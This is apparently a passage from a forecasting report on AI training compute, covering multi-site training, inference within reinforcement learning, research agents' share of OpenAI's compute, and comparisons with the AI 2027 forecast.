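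Microsoft's plans only partly fit that conclusion. It linked two sites well before either reached a gigawatt, but it also plans to expand Wisconsin to 2.3 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected in November 2025 that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100e. The two Fairwater sites together should have only 1.7 million by then, but six months later Wisconsin alone should have 4.5 million. Linking sites may therefore matter most when training runs outgrow existing campuses before the next large one opens.

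### When to add sites together

A forecaster should treat several sites as one cluster only with evidence for all of the following:

1. **One user.** The same developer can assign chips at every site to the run.
2. **A sufficient link.** The connection is fast enough for the training method.
3. **Compatible chips.** The developer's software can use the different chips in one job without losing much speed or quality.
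4. **Simultaneous availability.** The chips are running, and free of other work, during the same weeks.

The largest possible run is then the sum of what the developer can use at each site, minus a few percent for communication. Without this evidence, the largest single site is the safer estimate.

Fairwater's link and chips suit training across campuses. Its sites have a dedicated network, and Epoch AI estimates that both use Nvidia's B200 generation. The chips may not stay matched, because the projections for Wisconsin imply that the buildings due in 2028 will have about twice as much computing power per megawatt. The developer could then give faster chips a larger part of each batch, as it would with sites of different sizes.

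Other developers' sites are harder to combine. Anthropic uses Amazon's chips at Project Rainier and Nvidia's at Colossus. Google's test with two generations of its own TPUs is weak evidence that a frontier run could mix chips from different companies, so those sites should be treated as separate.

Even when several campuses can train one model together, the start date can limit how much computing capacity the run has. A 90-day run that started at both Fairwater sites in mid-April 2026 would have had 834,000 H100e. The other Atlanta buildings opened two months later, and a conventional run could have used them only by stopping to reorganize.

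The biggest uncertainty about Fairwater is how Microsoft and OpenAI share it. The table shows how much this affects an estimate of OpenAI's largest possible run in late 2026. We assume that Abilene's 824 megawatts of IT power can run about 1 million H100e, as it could if the chips were GB200s.

| What the forecaster counts | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Both Fairwater sites, if OpenAI has half of each | 610,000 |
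| Atlanta alone, if OpenAI has all of it | 770,000 |
| Abilene alone | 1,000,000 |
| Both Fairwater sites, if OpenAI has all of both | 1,220,000 |
| Abilene and both Fairwater sites | 2,210,000 |

If OpenAI can use the full capacity of both Microsoft Fairwater sites for one training run, counting only Atlanta understates the largest possible run by 37%, and counting only Abilene understates it by 18%. Adding all three sites overstates it by 82%, because there is no evidence of a suitable link between Microsoft's sites and Abilene, which runs on Oracle's cloud. If OpenAI can use only half of Fairwater's capacity, its largest possible run is at Abilene, and the sum of all three sites is more than twice the size of that run.

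The link requirement will be easier to meet if developers start using methods like DiLoCo for frontier models. A trillion-parameter run would then need tens of gigabits per second rather than tens of terabits, which many more pairs of sites could supply. The 2.2 million H100e might then be a realistic upper limit for OpenAI, if it could take all three sites away from customers and other research at the same time.

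It wouldn't make sense to add up the chips of unrelated owners. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* distinguishes one company's linked campuses from projects that pool spare computers over the internet. INTELLECT-1, which many contributors trained in many locations, is a pooled project. Such projects show that training can work over slow connections, but no single user could assign all the world's scattered chips to one model.

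## Inference used for training and research

One kind of training can already use scattered chips without a method like DiLoCo, because much of its computation is inference. During inference, a model's weights stay fixed whether its output goes to a customer, to a researcher or back into training. A forecaster who subtracts all inference from a developer's computing capacity therefore also subtracts some training.

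### One round of reinforcement learning

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, document a reinforcement learning run in unusual detail. Their company, Prime Intellect, builds software for pooling computers over the internet. It took an existing 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, QwQ-32B, and trained it further on a set of 285,000 math and coding problems. Volunteers' machines generated the attempts, and a central cluster updated the weights. Each round had six steps:

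| Step | In INTELLECT-2 | Type of work |
|---|---|---|
| Send out the current weights | 62 gigabytes, in 14 minutes on average | Data transfer |
| Generate attempts | 16 answers to each of 256 problems | Inference |
| Verify the attempts | Trusted machines rerun a sample to confirm that volunteers used the right model | Inference |
| Score the attempts | Software compares math answers with the solution and tests the code | Ordinary computing |
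| Recompute probabilities | The central cluster runs the attempts through its own copy of the model | Inference |
| Update the weights | Eight updates, each from 512 attempts | Weight updates |

Only the last step changes the model, but the earlier steps are also necessary. When another model judges the answers, scoring is inference too.

An attempt earned one point if it was correct and none if it was wrong, minus a penalty for missing a requested length. The update makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored better than others on the same problem. If all 16 attempts at a problem score the same, they provide no training signal, so Prime Intellect kept generating attempts until it had a full batch from problems where the scores differed.

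This filtering takes a lot of compute when problems are hard. Ignoring the length penalty, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail all 16 attempts with probability 0.9¹⁶, or 19%. If it succeeds only 1% of the time, that probability is 85%, and it must attempt almost seven such problems on average to find one it can learn from.

### The share of generation

Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation took 4.5 times as much computation as the weight updates, or about four fifths of the total. They expect that share to rise as models reason for longer and train on harder problems. Prime Intellect's business would benefit if they are right, but the filtering arithmetic supports their prediction.

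The 4.5-to-1 ratio of generation to updates is higher than one would expect from the computation needed per token. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives the standard approximations that generating a token takes two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six. If the model learned from every token it generated, updates would need three times as much computation as generation. For generation to use 4.5 times as much computation as updates, the model would have to generate 13.5 tokens for every token used in an update.

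Prime Intellect may have discarded that many, but the ratio could also reflect the capacity of the machines rather than the useful arithmetic they did. Chips generate text at low utilization. Suppose they reach 10% during generation, the middle of the range that Denain and Wu use for reinforcement learning, and 35% during updates. The chip time per token, in units of operations per parameter at full speed, is then:

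generation: 2 ÷ 0.10 = 20

update: 6 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 17

Generation would take 54% of the chip time even if no attempts were discarded. If about four tokens were generated for every one used, generation would take 4.5 times as much chip time as training.

Low utilization also affects estimates of a run's size. If 82% of the chips generate text at 10% utilization and the rest update the model at 35%, average utilization is about 14.5%. A forecaster who applied the usual 35% to the whole run would overestimate its operations by a factor of 2.4.

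INTELLECT-2 is one mid-sized run, and a frontier developer could split its chips between generation and training quite differently. A developer that trained on easier problems, or used faster software to generate text, would need a smaller share of its chips for generation.

### Generating attempts at other sites

In the main INTELLECT-2 run, the volunteers' machines took 29 minutes after receiving new weights to supply enough verified attempts for a batch, and the central cluster took 21 minutes to train on it. Prime Intellect let the volunteers use weights that were two rounds old so that the cluster would not sit idle.

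Generating with old weights could make training worse. Jaghouar and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that rewards rose just as quickly with weights up to four rounds old. Other developers, including Meta for Llama 4, have also separated generation from updates, though not necessarily at distant sites.

INTELLECT-2 is better evidence that this arrangement works than that it produces a much stronger model. Its score on a 2024 math competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8, but its score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already undergone.

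The arrangement places much lower demands on the network than pre-training does. The weights of a trillion-parameter model are as large as its gradients, so they also take 27 minutes to cross a link of 10 gigabits per second. That would be far too slow in the pre-training example above, where the sites exchange gradients every 16 seconds. In a reinforcement learning run with 20-minute rounds, the weights would arrive less than two rounds late. A frontier developer would probably want shorter rounds, but even with one-minute rounds, sending every new version on time would take only about 270 gigabits per second, and a single fiber pair can carry 51 terabits per second.

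A developer could therefore use more than one campus for a reinforcement learning run without connecting them into one cluster. Suppose it has a campus with 400,000 H100e and needs four chips generating attempts for every chip performing updates. If the whole run stays on that campus, 320,000 H100e generate attempts and 80,000 perform updates. If generation moves elsewhere, all 400,000 can perform updates while 1.6 million at other sites generate attempts, so the run can grow to 2 million H100e.

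Few developers have 1.6 million H100e to spare for generation, and the larger run might not learn five times as fast. Extra chips let the model make more attempts at once, but they don't shorten the longest attempts, because a model generates its tokens in sequence. Still, the example shows that the size of the largest single site isn't a firm upper limit for this kind of training.

### Subtracting inference twice

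A developer's accounts will usually include the chips that generate attempts under research, even though those chips are doing inference. Suppose a developer has 1 million H100e, divided as follows:

| Use | Capacity (H100e) | Inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 400,000 | Yes |
| Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | 240,000 | Yes |
| Research agents | 50,000 | Yes |
| Weight updates, pre-training and other experiments | 310,000 | No |

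Inference takes 69% of this invented fleet, but serving customers takes only 40%. A forecaster who subtracted all inference would count only 310,000 H100e as available for research, instead of 600,000. The same problem affects older figures that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite, such as Google's statement that inference took 60% of its machine-learning energy from 2019 to 2021, so a forecaster can't use them to calculate how much compute a developer has left after serving its customers.

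### Research agents at OpenAI

Developers also run models as assistants for their own researchers. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median member of its research organization was using more than $600 of inference a day by mid-August, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and a tenth of the organization's members were using more than $7,000. In total, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor, whereas until June they had worked less than the humans did.

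Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, read approximate values for this use off OpenAI's chart. The median was near zero in February, about $50 a day in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August. From April, that is a 12-fold increase in four to five months, or a doubling every five or six weeks. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson fitted trend lines whose slope can change at certain dates and found that the recent growth was slightly faster.

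The amount of computing may have grown more slowly than the dollar value. Willison guesses that the jump in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Switching to a model with a higher price per token would have raised spending even if staff used no more tokens.

The share of OpenAI's compute that goes to these agents is uncertain but can be roughly estimated. The top tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 a day and the next 40% at least $600, so the average across all researchers was at least $940. If spending follows a lognormal distribution (a common shape for skewed quantities) that fits both reported figures, the average was about $3,800.

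If the research organization had 2,000 people, they would have used $1.9 million to $7.6 million of inference a day. OpenAI's early plan for 2026 was to spend $46 billion on compute, or $126 million a day. If inference costs OpenAI half of what it charges, the agents used about 1% to 3% of its compute in August. The number of researchers and the cost ratio are both assumptions, so the true share could easily be outside this range.

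At that size, research agents hardly affect the compute available for training. But if their compute use had kept doubling every month, it would have reached 16 times that level by mid-December, or 12% to 48% of the planned total. Either growth has slowed or research agents have become one of OpenAI's main uses of compute.

Monitoring the agents takes additional inference. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference being monitored, with large differences between workloads.

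### Tracking compute by use

This shift would be easier to follow if developers reported it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for how far AI has taken over AI research and what effects this has. They include how a company divides its compute among uses and what share of its research spending goes to capital rather than labor.

Chan and colleagues think the compute metric is relatively easy for companies to track. Because the figures are commercially sensitive, they recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Outside organizations can also make estimates from public sources, as Epoch AI already does in its explorer of chip users, which divides developers' compute between research, training and inference.

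A breakdown of compute use would help forecasters most if it listed customer-serving inference, inference within training runs, and research agents separately. An industry total would show whether agents were displacing experiments, but not how developers differ. The size of the largest training run depends on how one developer uses its compute, so forecasters would still have to guess how far that developer departs from the average.

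Chan and colleagues advise using several metrics together because none reliably measures automation on its own. For example, a rising share of compute for agents could mean agents are doing more of the research, or that they are using more tokens for the same work.

### Do research agents bring forward timelines?

The argument for counting research agents in AI timelines is that they can speed up the search for better training methods, even if they leave fewer chips for training. OpenAI has some evidence of this. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, its researchers asked human colleagues for technical help less often, and agents succeeded at more of the tasks researchers gave them.

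The evidence is weaker than it seems. OpenAI points out that its compute also grew a lot, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. More experiments also don't necessarily produce more discoveries.

Experiments need chips, which may limit how much agents can help. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, says that experiments account for a substantial share of the cost of frontier AI research. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear. Chan and colleagues write that a shortage of compute could reduce any acceleration, though they think at least some speedup is plausible.

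A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose experiments take a fraction *e* of a project's time, people's work takes the rest, and agents make that work *s* times faster:

speedup of the project = 1 ÷ (*e* + (1 − *e*) ÷ *s*)

If agents work ten times as fast as people and experiments take 60% of a project's time, the project goes 1.56 times as fast. Infinitely fast agents would raise that only to 1.67. If experiments take 20% of the time, agents ten times as fast as people make the project go 3.6 times as fast.

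If a developer moves a tenth of the chips used for experiments to running the agents, and the experiments slow down in proportion, the speedup in the first case falls from 1.56 to 1.42, so the move is still well worth making. The model leaves out that agents might design better experiments or catch errors before a run starts, either of which would reduce *e*.

Research agents therefore belong in a forecast of how quickly methods improve. The operations their chips perform should not be counted toward a training run, because the agents' output doesn't directly change the next model's weights. But the developer could reassign those chips to a run, so they are part of the developer's research compute and should not be subtracted along with the chips that serve customers.

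### Moving chips from customers to training

Developers can move chips between kinds of research. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models to more secure systems because of preliminary evidence that they might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decline.

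These percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the GPUs in the analyzed workloads before the restriction, and that the total number of GPUs in those workloads fell by only about 2% afterward. The one-quarter figure comes from an abnormal period, when most Astra runs were tests of new safeguards, so it isn't a good estimate of the largest run's share. But the episode shows that OpenAI could find other research uses for its chips within a week.

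Taking chips from customers is harder. The developer may not control them, as when a cloud company runs the developer's models for its own clients. When it does control them, it has to give up a growing amount of revenue. Emberson and Sevilla estimate in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the supply of inference. Epoch AI expects a shortage soon, especially for agents that work with long texts. It expects prices for the best models to rise and everyday users to get cheaper, smaller models. The calculation assumes that the chips run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, so the shortage could be larger or smaller for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

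Higher prices could also free chips that could go to training, because a developer could earn the same revenue with fewer chips. Whether the developer then used the spare chips for research would depend on how many customers were still waiting for capacity.

If the developer did decide to move a serving site to training, the site's network and chips would limit what it could do there:

| Work moved to the site | Network needed | Effect of inference-optimized chips |
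|---|---|---|
| Research agents | Ordinary | Little or no loss |
| Generation for reinforcement learning | Fast enough to receive new weights | Little or no loss |
| Small experiments | Fast within a small group of chips | Some loss |
| Large pre-training run | Fast across the whole site | Potentially large loss |

A company that builds a site only for inference can save money by connecting its chips in small groups. Adding a fast network later would require new switches and cables, and would probably interrupt service to customers for a long time. A former training campus like Colossus 1 already has the network, so it would be much easier to switch back to training.

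Chips specialized for inference could create a more lasting division between training and inference capacity. Google's new inference TPU can still train models, but a chip designed even more narrowly for inference might have too little arithmetic capacity, or too slow a connection to other chips, to be worth using for pre-training.

Chips specialized for inference could still generate attempts for reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer has 800,000 H100e of inference chips and 200,000 H100e of training chips. A pre-training run could use only the training chips, but a reinforcement learning run that needs four H100e to generate attempts for every one H100e to update the model could use all 1 million. Specialization would therefore reduce the largest possible pre-training run much more than the largest reinforcement learning run, provided the developer could stop using the inference chips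 to serve customers.

### Why inference capacity grew faster

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Agentic inference means running agents, which typically read long texts and generate many tokens. Epoch AI estimated agentic capacity by combining chip sales with an index of how well each chip performs this work. The computing figure counts 8-bit operations, as H100e does.

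Newer chips explain most of the difference. Agentic inference depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and newer chips have improved more at it than at 8-bit arithmetic. If the older chips' performance didn't change, the size of the improvement follows from the two growth figures:

(4.6 − 1) ÷ (2.6 − 1) = 2.25

For each H100e, the chips added during the year could do 2.25 times as much agentic inference as those already in the stock.

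Both figures cover every user's chips, including those used to serve customers or recommend advertisements, rather than training capacity alone. Both are also based on sales, so some of the chips were not yet running. The 2.6-fold figure is the better guide to pre-training because it measures arithmetic, but it matches the growth of training capacity only if the share of chips available for training stays constant. Using 4.6 instead would overestimate two years' growth in arithmetic capacity by a factor of three.

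However, 2.6 may be too low for reinforcement learning. If generation takes 82% of a run's chip time and new chips generate 2.25 times as fast per H100e, a run using only new chips would finish the same work in 54% of the time, or do about 1.8 times as much work in the same time, as a run using the same number of H100e from the older stock. This assumes that the new chips speed up generating attempts as much as they speed up running agents for customers. The new chips would bring no comparable gain per H100e in pre-training.

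## What share to count: the cases compared

No developer has disclosed every step from its total capacity to its largest training run. The table shows what evidence exists for each case. Its rows can't be added up because they have different dates and some chips belong in two rows. For example, OpenAI probably uses part of Fairwater, and Anthropic rents part of Colossus.

| Case | Capacity (H100e) | User | Research share | Evidence on the largest run | Main uncertainty |
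|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, end of 2025 | 12–16 million operating | Five frontier developers had 38–51% | Unknown | None | Time from sale to operation |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | OpenAI | Half to two thirds | About 30% of the fleet for GPT-4.5, probably 8% or less for GPT-5 | How much of the fleet its newest models get |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.19 million | Anthropic | About 60%, perhaps more in early 2026 | None | Size of the fleet |
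| Google DeepMind, end of 2025 | 1.58 million of Google's 3.42 million | DeepMind and customers of its Gemini models | Perhaps 60% | A guess of 8,000–83,000 H100e for Gemini 2.5 | How Google divides its chips |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs, end of 2025 | 1.00 million | Meta's frontier lab | Unknown | 32,000 H100s for Llama 4 Behemoth | The lab's share of Meta's chips |
| Colossus, mid-2026 | 1.0–1.6 million | SpaceX, Anthropic, Google and Cursor | Unknown | Grok 4 may have used most of Colossus 1 | How many chips SpaceX kept |
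| Fairwater, June 2026 | 1.2 million | Microsoft and probably OpenAI | Unknown | No named model known to have used both sites | How the two companies share it |

OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each seem to have used between half and two thirds of their capacity for research in 2025, though the DeepMind figure involves a lot of guesswork. The same range is a fairly safe assumption for another frontier developer when only the size of its fleet is known.

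The largest run's share of the fleet varies far more. Llama 4 Behemoth used 13% of the chips Meta had for frontier AI, and GPT-4.5 used about 30% of OpenAI's fleet. If the guess about Gemini 2.5 is right, it used 2% to 20% of the 420,000 H100 equivalents that DeepMind had at the end of 2024. Grok 4 may have used 90% of Colossus 1, or 45% if xAI trained it at 8-bit precision.

Some of this variation has an obvious cause. xAI built Colossus 1 to train a single family of models, so it had fewer other uses for the chips. OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller because post-training had become a better use of compute, while its fleet kept growing. A fleet grows every month, but a developer starts a much larger run only when it has the site, the data and tested methods. The largest run's share of the fleet therefore tends to fall gradually between big runs and then jump. One developer's share is a poor guide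 to another's, or to its own a year later.

### One estimate for the end of 2025

For OpenAI, the calculation from the world's chips to one run is:

16 million × 11% × 50% × 40% ≈ 350,000 H100e

OpenAI's fleet was 11% of the world's operating stock, its research capacity 5.4%, and the run 2.2%.

The 40% is an assumption. It fits GPT-4.5, which used about 30% of OpenAI's fleet when research took about 74% of the company's compute spending, and so used about 40% of its research capacity. A three-month run on 40% of a constant research fleet would use 10% of the year's research compute, close to the 9.6% that Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI's final runs in 2024. But most of that 9.6% is the same GPT-4.5 estimate, so it adds little independent support. For GPT-5, the calculation gives at most 16%.

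Over 90 days at 30% utilization, the run would perform

350,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations

with 8-bit arithmetic, or about 8 × 10²⁶ with 16-bit arithmetic. That is 3.2 or 1.6 times the estimate for Grok 4. The utilization is a little lower than the 35% in earlier examples because larger runs lose more time to communication and failures.

The next table changes one input at a time.

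| Input | Central value | Range | H100e in the run | Operations (10²⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capacity | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 250,000–440,000 | 1.2–2.0 |
| Research share | 50% | 50–67% | 350,000–460,000 | 1.6–2.1 |
| Run's share of research | 40% | 15–70% | 130,000–610,000 | 0.6–2.8 |
| Length of the run | 90 days | 60–120 days | 350,000 | 1.1–2.1 |
| Utilization | 30% | 20–40% | 350,000 | 1.1–2.1 |
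| Arithmetic | 8-bit | 16-bit or 8-bit | 350,000 | 0.8–1.6 |

If the errors are independent and each range is roughly a 90% interval, the run had between 130,000 and 700,000 H100e, or about 1% to 4% of the world's operating stock. It performed between 3 × 10²⁶ and 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Most of the uncertainty about the number of chips comes from the run's share of research, which is also the input with the least evidence.

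The world's stock isn't in the table because it doesn't affect the size of the run. The estimate of OpenAI's fleet comes from the company's power disclosures, so if only 12 million H100e were operating worldwide, the run would still have 350,000, but its share of the total would be 2.9% instead of 2.2%.

### An update for the end of 2026

Newer evidence supports a rougher version of the same estimate. At the current pace, chip makers will have sold 52 million H100e by the end of 2026. About 41 million of those will be running by then if chips start running one quarter after they are sold.

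For OpenAI, Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. If all the added power runs GB200s, OpenAI will have 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e. A fleet growing smoothly from 1.74 million to 6 million H100e averages 3.4 million over the year, which costs $51 billion at $1.70 an hour. That is close to the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spending. If OpenAI pays 30% more per hour, $50 billion covers growth to only about 3.8 million. But its higher forecast of cash burn suggests it may also have raised its compute budget.

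If we take 6 million and leave the other shares unchanged, one run would have 1.2 million H100e, or 2.9% of the world's operating stock. In 90 days it could perform 5.5 × 10²⁷ operations at 8-bit precision.

A pre-training run of that size may be too large for OpenAI's sites. Abilene has about 1 million H100e, and the two Fairwater sites together would give OpenAI 1.2 million only if it got every chip. At the end of 2025, the assumed 350,000 H100e would already have taken up nearly all of the 388,000 then running at Fairwater's Atlanta site. OpenAI's largest pre-training run could therefore use less than 40% of its research capacity because the rest is at other sites.

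### The error in years

Treating all 16 million operating H100e as one training run overstates the run about 46-fold. To convert an error of this kind into time, a forecaster can ask how long training runs would take to grow by the same factor:

years = ln(overstatement) ÷ ln(annual growth)

With fourfold annual growth, which is near the historical trend for frontier runs, a 46-fold error is worth 2.8 years. Smaller mistakes cost less:

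| What the forecaster treats as one run | Overstatement | Years at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| All operating AI chips | 46× | 2.8 |
| The five leading developers' chips | 18× | 2.1 |
| OpenAI's whole fleet | 5× | 1.2 |
| OpenAI's research capacity | 2.5× | 0.7 |
| The right chips, but with the 8-bit peak for a 16-bit run | 2× | 0.5 |

For example, suppose someone expects a certain capability once a single run reaches 7 × 10²⁸ operations. At the end of 2025, the world's operating chips could have performed that many in 90 days, so someone forecasting from the total would conclude that enough hardware already existed. If runs were 46 times smaller then and grew fourfold a year, they would reach that size in the autumn of 2028.

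Because the run's size is uncertain, the delay could be anywhere from 2.3 to 3.5 years. The growth rate matters about as much, since the central estimate is 3.5 years with threefold growth and 2.4 years with fivefold growth.

A forecast based only on growth avoids this error, because it scales up a run of known size and doesn't use the total itself. Only a change in the run's share matters. In the estimates above, the world's operating stock grows 2.6-fold in 2026 while OpenAI's run grows 3.4-fold, because OpenAI's share of the stock rises from 11% to 15%. Ignoring that change would make the forecast too low by a factor of 1.3, or about two and a half months of the run's growth.

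The share can change much more than that. An estimate of GPT-5's training compute that scaled up GPT-4.5's run in proportion to OpenAI's fleet would have been off by a factor of at least four, or a year of growth.

The starting share also determines how long training runs can keep growing faster than the world's stock of chips. If runs grow fourfold a year and the stock grows 2.6-fold, a run that starts at 2.2% of the stock reaches 11% in 3.7 years. A forecaster who assumed that one run already used most of the world's chips would wrongly conclude that this growth had to slow immediately.

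### Which chips to count

The right count depends on what the forecaster wants to know. The table applies five different counts to OpenAI at the end of 2025.

| Question | Chips to count | H100e | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is a big run likely to be? | The run's assumed share of research capacity | 350,000 | 2.2% |
| How large could a pre-training run be? | The largest site, or set of linked sites, that OpenAI could clear of other work | 390,000 at Fairwater Atlanta, if it had the whole site | 2.4% |
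| How large could a reinforcement learning run be? | All research capacity | 870,000 | 5.4% |
| How much computing is there for developing better methods? | All research capacity, including research agents and data generation | 870,000 | 5.4% |
| How much could OpenAI use if it stopped serving customers? | The whole fleet | 1,740,000 | 11% |

The largest possible run is an upper limit, and to reach it a developer would have to stop experiments that the next model depends on. This limit is useful for estimating what a developer could do in a race or an emergency, but the likely run size is more useful for predicting the next model.

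Reinforcement learning has a higher limit than pre-training because only the chips that update the weights have to be in one cluster. If four chips generate samples for each chip that updates the weights, 174,000 of the 870,000 H100e have to be in one cluster.

The count of research capacity includes both internal inference and training runs, so adding a run to it would count the same chips twice.

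Adding up research computing across companies gives the total that goes into frontier AI development. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind together had perhaps 2.6 to 2.9 million H100e for research at the end of 2025, or 16% to 18% of the operating stock. No single training run could use all of it, but each company can learn from the others' published results and products.

### What AI 2027 assumed

The April 2025 compute forecast that accompanies AI 2027 is unusually explicit about these shares. It follows a fictional leading company with spending and a chip fleet based on OpenAI's. Multiplying the company's share of the world's chips by a run's share of the company's chips gives that run's share of the world's chips.

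| Training run | Period | Company's share of the world's chips | Run's share of the company's chips | Run's share of the world's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 6% | 40% | 2.4% |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 9% | 40% | 3.6% |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 14% | 36% | 5.0% |
| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | 16% | 24% | 3.8% |
| Agent-4 | August to December 2027 | 18% | 20% | 3.6% |

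AI 2027 correctly counts only part of the buildout as training capacity. Its shares are of the same order of magnitude as the 1% to 4% estimated above.

AI 2027's forecast of total capacity has also held up well. It expected a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and chip makers had sold about 20 million. It expected the leading company to have 9% of the stock, or 1.6 million, during the Agent-1 run, and OpenAI had 1.74 million. For the end of 2026, it expected a world stock of 40 million, less than the 52 million that the current trend implies. It underestimated spending by more, forecasting that the leading company would spend $30 billion in 2026, while OpenAI has committed about $50 billion.

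The runs themselves look too large. Agent-1, which was to be under way at the end of 2025, uses 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, five times the 8 × 10²⁶ in the worked estimate. At fourfold annual growth, that is a difference of more than a year. Agent-1 uses 1.9 times as many chips, but most of the gap arises because it lasts eight months instead of 90 days. Outside estimates of the length of the largest runs are usually three to four months, according to gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

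In AI 2027, one big training run follows another almost without a break, so the 40% share applies nearly all year. The estimate for GPT-4.5 suggests that a share of this size is possible for a few months. But over all of 2024, OpenAI's final training runs took only about 7% of its compute spending. Definitions may explain some of the gap, since AI 2027's category presumably includes failed runs and unreleased models.

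The forecast also divides up the rest of the company's compute:

| Use | 2025 | 2026 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| Research agents | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

AI 2027 calls this part a best guess rather than an informed forecast. For 2025, it put customers' share of compute at 30%, but they used about half of OpenAI's. OpenAI's early plan for 2026 gave customers 31%, close to the 28% in the table, but unexpected demand may have disrupted that plan too.

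In the 2027 column, compute shifts from training runs to experiments. AI 2027 argues that once AI does most of the research work, the chips needed to test ideas become the bottleneck. The company's fleet grows from an average of 4 million H100e in 2026 to 15 million in the last quarter of 2027, but the part used for training runs grows only from 1.6 million to 3 million. Holding the training share constant would give 6 million, twice as much.

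AI 2027's figures for 2027 can't be tested yet. Research agents used perhaps 1% to 3% of OpenAI's compute in August 2026, which is consistent with the paper's 4% for that year. But if their use keeps doubling every month or so, it will soon pass the 6% predicted for late 2027. AI 2027 also predicts no large pre-training runs in 2027, with 95% of training compute going to post-training by the end of the year. That looks less likely now that pre-training is improving quickly again.

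### Shares in forecasts of model counts

Some forecasts predict how many models will exceed a compute threshold, rather than the size of the largest one. They estimate how a year's releases will be distributed by training compute, then count those above the threshold. To derive that count from the total supply of chips, a forecaster also needs to assume what share of the supply goes to training and how much of that share the largest models use.

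Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected from investment and the distribution of compute that 10 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Training a model at that threshold in 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilization takes about 43,000 H100e for 90 days. The 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025 could have trained around 370 such models at once, so training ten would have used less than 3% of them for 90 days.

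So chips alone would have allowed far more such models than Epoch AI expected. Most of the world's chips were used for other work, and few developers had enough capacity in one place or a reason to train at that scale. A larger total also doesn't necessarily mean more models above the threshold. If the leading developers put all their new chips into bigger runs, the largest model grows but the number of models above the threshold stays the same.

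### What OpenAI's loss record says about compute

Direct evidence about recent runs is scarce, but in November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of their results, the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). OpenAI released the figures as a step toward shared safety standards, though Pachocki, its chief scientist, acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

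Loss measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Each token in the test text is scored by the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these scores (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect model would have a loss of zero.

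OpenAI tested 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. This means the typical probability a model gave the correct token rose by about 2% a year at first and then by 17%.

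The main estimate of the acceleration is a factor of seven, but METR gives a range of four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for a better result from the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in the last two of those years. If pre-training runs had grown at the same rate, loss should have fallen noticeably. The nearly flat loss therefore supports the other evidence that most of OpenAI's new capacity went to customers, experiments and post-training.

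The sudden improvement in 2026 is harder to interpret. Growth in total capacity can't explain it, because OpenAI's fleet was growing about fourfold a year before the break and at the same rate or somewhat more slowly afterward. Either OpenAI began to put a larger share of its chips into pre-training, or it got more out of each operation, or the measurement is misleading.

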